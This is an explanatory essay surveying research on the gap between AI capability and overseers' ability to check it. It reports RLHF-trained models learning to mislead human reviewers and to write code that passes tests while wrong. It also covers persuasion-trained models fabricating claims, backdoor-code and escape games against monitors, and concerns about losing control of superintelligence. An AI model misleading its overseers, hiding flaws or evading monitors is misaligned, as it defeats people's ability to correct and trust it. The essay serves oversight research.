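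Splitting a judgement into parts works less well when a bad part doesn't make the whole wrong. Elasky and colleagues saw this in debates about mathematics problems with a single final answer. Models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could correctly point out a bad step and still mislead a judge who had to decide only whether the answer was right. They think mathematics graded with a rubric would suit debate better, because each rubric item is a separate claim about the solution.

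Detecting deception is hard to split into parts because each part of a conversation can look innocent. Xu and colleagues suggest checking whether the assistant's behaviour in each part fits its stated goal, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages marked. It may also help to divide the work by what each judge is good at. In the Hidden Agenda conversations, people without help and the model each caught almost exactly the cases the other missed. People noticed when the assistant was steering someone into finding a researcher's email address, while the model was better at spotting suspicious links.

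In a release decision, a critic could help a lot by finding one fault in an experiment that the whole case depends on. But if the critic finds nothing, the overseer still has to decide how relevant the experiments are and how many would fail together.

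## Is the gap between what models can do and what overseers can check widest where no checker exists?

The claim that the gap is widest where no checker exists is plausible but unproven for judgements such as a release decision, because both the model's ability and the overseer's are very hard to measure without a checker. The claim looks wrong for tasks that divide into separate facts. Code, which has only partial checkers, may also have a wider gap than some tasks with no checker.

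### Two ends of a gap

For a domain *D*, such as bug fixes, we can write the gap as

$$\text{gap}(D) = M(D) - V(D)$$

Here *M* is the hardest task the model performs well, and *V* is the hardest task the overseer can reliably judge. The time a skilled person would need to do a task is a rough measure of its difficulty. If a model writes good fixes for bugs that would take an engineer eight hours, but a reviewer can reliably judge only fixes that would take up to three hours, the gap is five hours. If the reviewer is reliable up to twenty hours, the gap is negative and the reviewer can check anything the model does well.

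The gap widens when the model improves, and also when its mistakes become harder to spot, because that lowers *V*. *V* also depends on the overseer's tools. Lean's kernel can check 43 million lines of proof, which no mathematician could do by hand. The table assumes an overseer who uses any checker that exists and splits the rest of the judgement into smaller questions.

| Kind of domain | Example | What the model can do | What the overseer can reliably check | Likely gap |
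|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full checker | A proof in Lean | Prove conjectures that defeated mathematicians for decades | The whole proof, once someone has confirmed the statement | None for the proof, some for the statement |
| Partial checker | A bug fix with tests | Often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more | What the tests cover, plus what a reviewer has time to read | Above zero, though better tests narrow it |
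| No checker, separable parts | A biography with thirty factual claims | Write fluently, with some false claims | Each claim a reference work can settle, but not what the writer left out | Small |
| No checker, one overall judgement | Advice on releasing a new model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, possibly the widest |

The biography is a counterexample to the broadest version of the mismatch claim because it has no checker, yet an overseer can look up most of what matters. The claim is more likely to hold in the last row, where the evidence is weakest.

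### Training for approval

The main argument for a wide gap in the last row is that training a model on human approval leaves mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues point out.

In a hypothetical set of 100 safety analyses written by a model, reviewers approve every correct one, and catch 90% of obvious mistakes and 10% of subtle ones. Training on their approval then corrects half of the analyses that had an obvious mistake and leaves the other half with a subtle mistake instead.

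| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct analyses | 60 | 75 |
| Analyses with an obvious mistake | 30 | 0 |
| Analyses with a subtle mistake | 10 | 25 |
| Approved by reviewers | 72 | 97.5 |
| Wrong but approved | 12 | 22.5 |
| Share of mistakes caught | 70% | 10% |

The model has improved while the reviewers are only as skilled as before. They now miss 90% of its mistakes, up from 30%, so *M* has risen and *V* has fallen.

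The outcome depends on what replaces the obvious mistakes. If all 30 of those analyses had become correct, reviewers would have approved only 9 wrong ones, fewer than before training. They would still have caught only 10% of the mistakes, but there would have been far fewer mistakes.

In many fields, later work exposes the mistakes that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. It works badly for deciding whether to release a model, because the first sign of a mistake could be a dangerous one already in use.

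Models may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, a model can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues. If one model writes a safety test for another, the second model could therefore recognise it as a test from details that no human reviewer would check.

### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what replaced the obvious mistakes in two small models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward that imitates people's ratings. The experiment is old but still useful, because the researchers knew the right answers and could compare them with what people approved.

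One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements, and they didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved |
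|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward based on general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three cases. On the questions, the reviewers were wrong more than half the time after the first kind of training, which is worse than guessing.

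The question-answering model learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence, and to make consistent arguments with subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people look for. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the reviewers wrote.

The short time limit probably explains part of this result. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people well over ten minutes to read, so reviewers had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With an afternoon for each question, they would presumably have done much better. But more time helps only if reviewers would recognise the answer after looking for it, and nobody knows whether they would when the question is whether to release a model.

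The programming result also shows that approval can mislead people even in a domain with a checker. Wen and colleagues used two simple tests as the reward because their reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The dataset averaged 34 tests per problem, so a developer could have trained on all of them instead, but no larger set of tests is available for release advice.

Researchers can measure persuasion by comparing what a listener believes before and after hearing an argument, even when nobody knows whether the argument is sound. A model's persuasiveness can therefore improve quickly on topics where its accuracy can't. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive, though this doesn't show whether they became less accurate.

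*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding only the change in belief substantially increased misaligned behaviour. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest ways of changing someone's mind. Models also fabricated claims, sometimes to deceive and sometimes because they were wrong.

The same study found that combining guidance on which strategies to use, a better starting model and a reward that took the strategy into account improved both persuasion and behaviour. So developers don't have to accept misleading arguments to get effective ones. But they have to recognise a misleading strategy before they can withhold the reward for it, and an invented statistic is easier to recognise than a misjudgement about whether an experiment is relevant.

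### Why the gap may be smaller than it looks

Training signals are weaker on tasks without a checker, so a model's ability may grow more slowly on them. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, for instance, training with a checker improved conversation much less than direct feedback did. If an overseer can reliably judge only simple safety questions and the model can answer only slightly harder ones, the gap between them is small.

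Models' ability exceeds people's most clearly in mathematics. If we compared models with unaided people, mathematics would probably have the widest gap, and the mismatch claim would be false. The gap closes only because the kernel checks the proofs. Code is therefore a serious candidate for the widest gap, because developers can train models intensively on tests that still miss a lot, as METR's maintainers found.

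People can also oversee better with help. In an early experiment from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it. Later results are more mixed, as Xu and colleagues found when they split questions between people and a model, but *V* isn't fixed at what one unaided person can judge.

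Any gap in safety judgements can be dangerous, even if it is smaller than the gap in code. A company can usually reverse a bad bug fix after users complain, but it may not be able to undo the release of a scheming model.

### Scoring without an answer key

To measure *M* and *V* for release advice, someone has to know which advice was right and which of the overseer's verdicts were right. Without that knowledge, developers may be tempted to use the overseer's approval as the score. Every answer the overseer approves then counts as good, so the measured gap is zero however wide the real one is. If Wen and colleagues had relied on approval, they would have concluded that their programming model had improved by 14.3 points.

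Even a partial checker can distort the measurement. METR's estimate of how long a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle was far shorter when maintainers scored its patches than when tests did. METR could discover this because maintainers can recognize a good patch. For release advice, there may be nobody who can make a comparable judgment.

Researchers have proposed several substitutes. One is to use tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The experts' verdicts serve as the answer key, and researchers test whether a method such as debate helps non-experts reach the same verdicts. For example, people with no training in biology could review a biology paper, and a biologist could score their reviews. Bowkis and colleagues recommend this approach alongside their proposed tests on completed research projects.

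The first substitute is weak because non-experts and experts may fail for different reasons. A non-expert reviewing a biology paper mostly lacks knowledge, which a good assistant can supply. Experts judging a safety assessment may all share a mistaken assumption. A method that fills gaps in knowledge could do nothing to correct that assumption, and the experiment wouldn't reveal this because it treats the experts as correct.

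To test aggregation separately, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents forecast sets of related events whose outcomes people later learn. For example, an agent might estimate the chance that three companies with a shared supplier all miss their delivery dates. An agent that multiplies the three probabilities as if the events were independent will do badly, as would an overseer who treated the ten safety studies as independent. This would at least show whether a model can handle dependence between events when the answers are known.

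Another substitute is to have one team hide errors in a body of research and another try to find them, so that the first team knows where the errors are. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models. Debate helped little or not at all compared with a single judge, and splitting the search among many agents gave a small improvement that could have been due to chance.

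Planted flaws may differ from those that arise naturally. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, at catching a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. On Wen and colleagues' own models, which had learned to mislead people as a side effect of ordinary training, it did no better than chance. The release-decision tree asks how relevant a small, deliberately deceptive model is to the new one, and this result is direct evidence that such a model can be a poor guide.

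### Oversight as a game with a winner

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, avoided the measurement problem by studying games in which somebody wins. A model they call the Guard tries to catch or stop another model, called Houdini. The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess, for each role. The probability that the Guard wins is

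$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

where *E_G* is the Guard's rating and *E_H* is Houdini's. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the Guard wins about 9% of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, to see which role benefited more as models improved. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily, and level off once it played perfectly. In a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, the results roughly followed this pattern.

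The last column of the table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when Houdini starts 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the secret killer among them | Both roles improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after hearing two debaters | Judges improved, debaters didn't | 51.7% |
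| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw in a program that passes its tests | Both roles improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improved, Houdinis mostly didn't | 9.4% |

The debate figure of 51.7% is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. It is much higher than the figures for the other games, but a player who acted at random would almost never win those.

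The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail.

Nested oversight can help only if the game already favours the overseer, the Guard. If the game favours neither side and ratings rise point for point with general ability, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only about 6% of the time, so splitting the gap lowers the chance of success. If the Guard has a built-in advantage of 400 points, one step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time and two steps both succeed about 58% of the time, though adding a third step lowers the overall chance again.

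Backdoor Code is the game most relevant to the mismatch claim. It's the only one of the four with a test suite and the only one in which Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if oversight fell behind fastest where checkers were missing. But the stronger models were better at producing a flaw that passed the tests and did what they intended, which the weaker models often failed to do. The stronger models weren't better at hiding a flaw that worked.

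These percentages don't measure how likely real oversight is to work. The researchers told the models to misbehave instead of training them to, and many of the hidden flaws would be obvious to a person. In Wargames, another model decided whether the AI had escaped. The estimates also assume that success at one step doesn't affect the next, and that the trends continue for models stronger than those tested.

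The measure of general ability is also a problem because it comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that some irregularities in their results may reflect how well a model suits people's tastes. So their study of whether overseers can keep up with models partly measures the models by human approval.

The games are useful for comparing oversight setups. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing setups that favour the overseer from the start and in which added capability helps the overseer more than the opponent. But every game needs a way to decide who won, so none can include a task whose result nobody can judge.

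### What four researchers expect

Evan Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have written or spoken recently about overseeing models more capable than people. They focus mainly on future models, so their views are more relevant to how the gap will change than to which domain has the widest gap now.

Hubinger wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, adapting a document for colleagues at Anthropic. He argued that overseeing a system smarter than you is hard because "you have no way of obtaining ground truth". But he didn't think developers had really faced this problem yet. He thought people could still understand what models did by reading the records, and needed help mainly because there was so much to read.

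That assessment is now a year old. Since then, AI agents have written proofs far too long for anyone to read, and Anthropic has found flaws in its training tasks that its older models weren't capable enough to catch. Both examples come from mathematics and code, so Hubinger may still be right about models' safety advice.

Hubinger wants oversight methods that still work when people can no longer check models against ground truth. He also suggests testing training methods in advance on models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave, since the researchers know what is wrong with them. He is especially hopeful about studying models' internal activity. A more capable model can pretend better during a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should get better at not thinking about its real aims. The failed detector in the experiment by Wen and colleagues gives reason for caution about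 the last two suggestions, though it was only one method tested on small models.

Irving, who helped invent debate and co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that supervision gets harder as models get stronger, and that "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale". He thinks the companies' mix of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but calls it "very dicey".

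One of Irving's reasons is that almost all the evidence comes from models that are still worse than people in many ways. Models' debates break down after a couple of exchanges, whereas people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. Today's experiments therefore don't show how debate would work between much stronger models. He hopes to learn more from mathematical theory and from small experiments designed to reproduce a particular obstacle, such as an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

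Irving is also wary of relying on good behaviour to carry over to new tasks. Around 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he doesn't think developers should depend on this as much as they do. If he is right, a model's reliable behaviour on tasks people can check is weak evidence of how it will behave on tasks they can't check.

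Yudkowsky is more pessimistic. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records the opening positions in his debate with Irving at a conference in August 2026. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Both think oversight is hard, so their dispute is largely about whether institutions like today's could align superintelligence at all.

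A month later, Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argued that the part of a model that talks to the user doesn't seem to control the part that writes code or prose. He compared the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who reassured the Soviets, probably sincerely, because Berlin hadn't told him about the invasion. Yudkowsky based this on his impression from using two leading models, not on measurements. If he is right, an overseer who relies on a model's answers about its own work could get sincere explanations that have little to do with what the model did.

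Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he gave his personal view that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. He thinks it quite likely that at some point in a rapid acceleration "we'll be unable to control the AI systems we're producing". He also doubts that risk assessment is mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong, which is partly a worry about the measurement problem.

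In Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the acceleration. People, or overseers they trust, would then have to judge quickly, and without a checker, whether that solution was sound.
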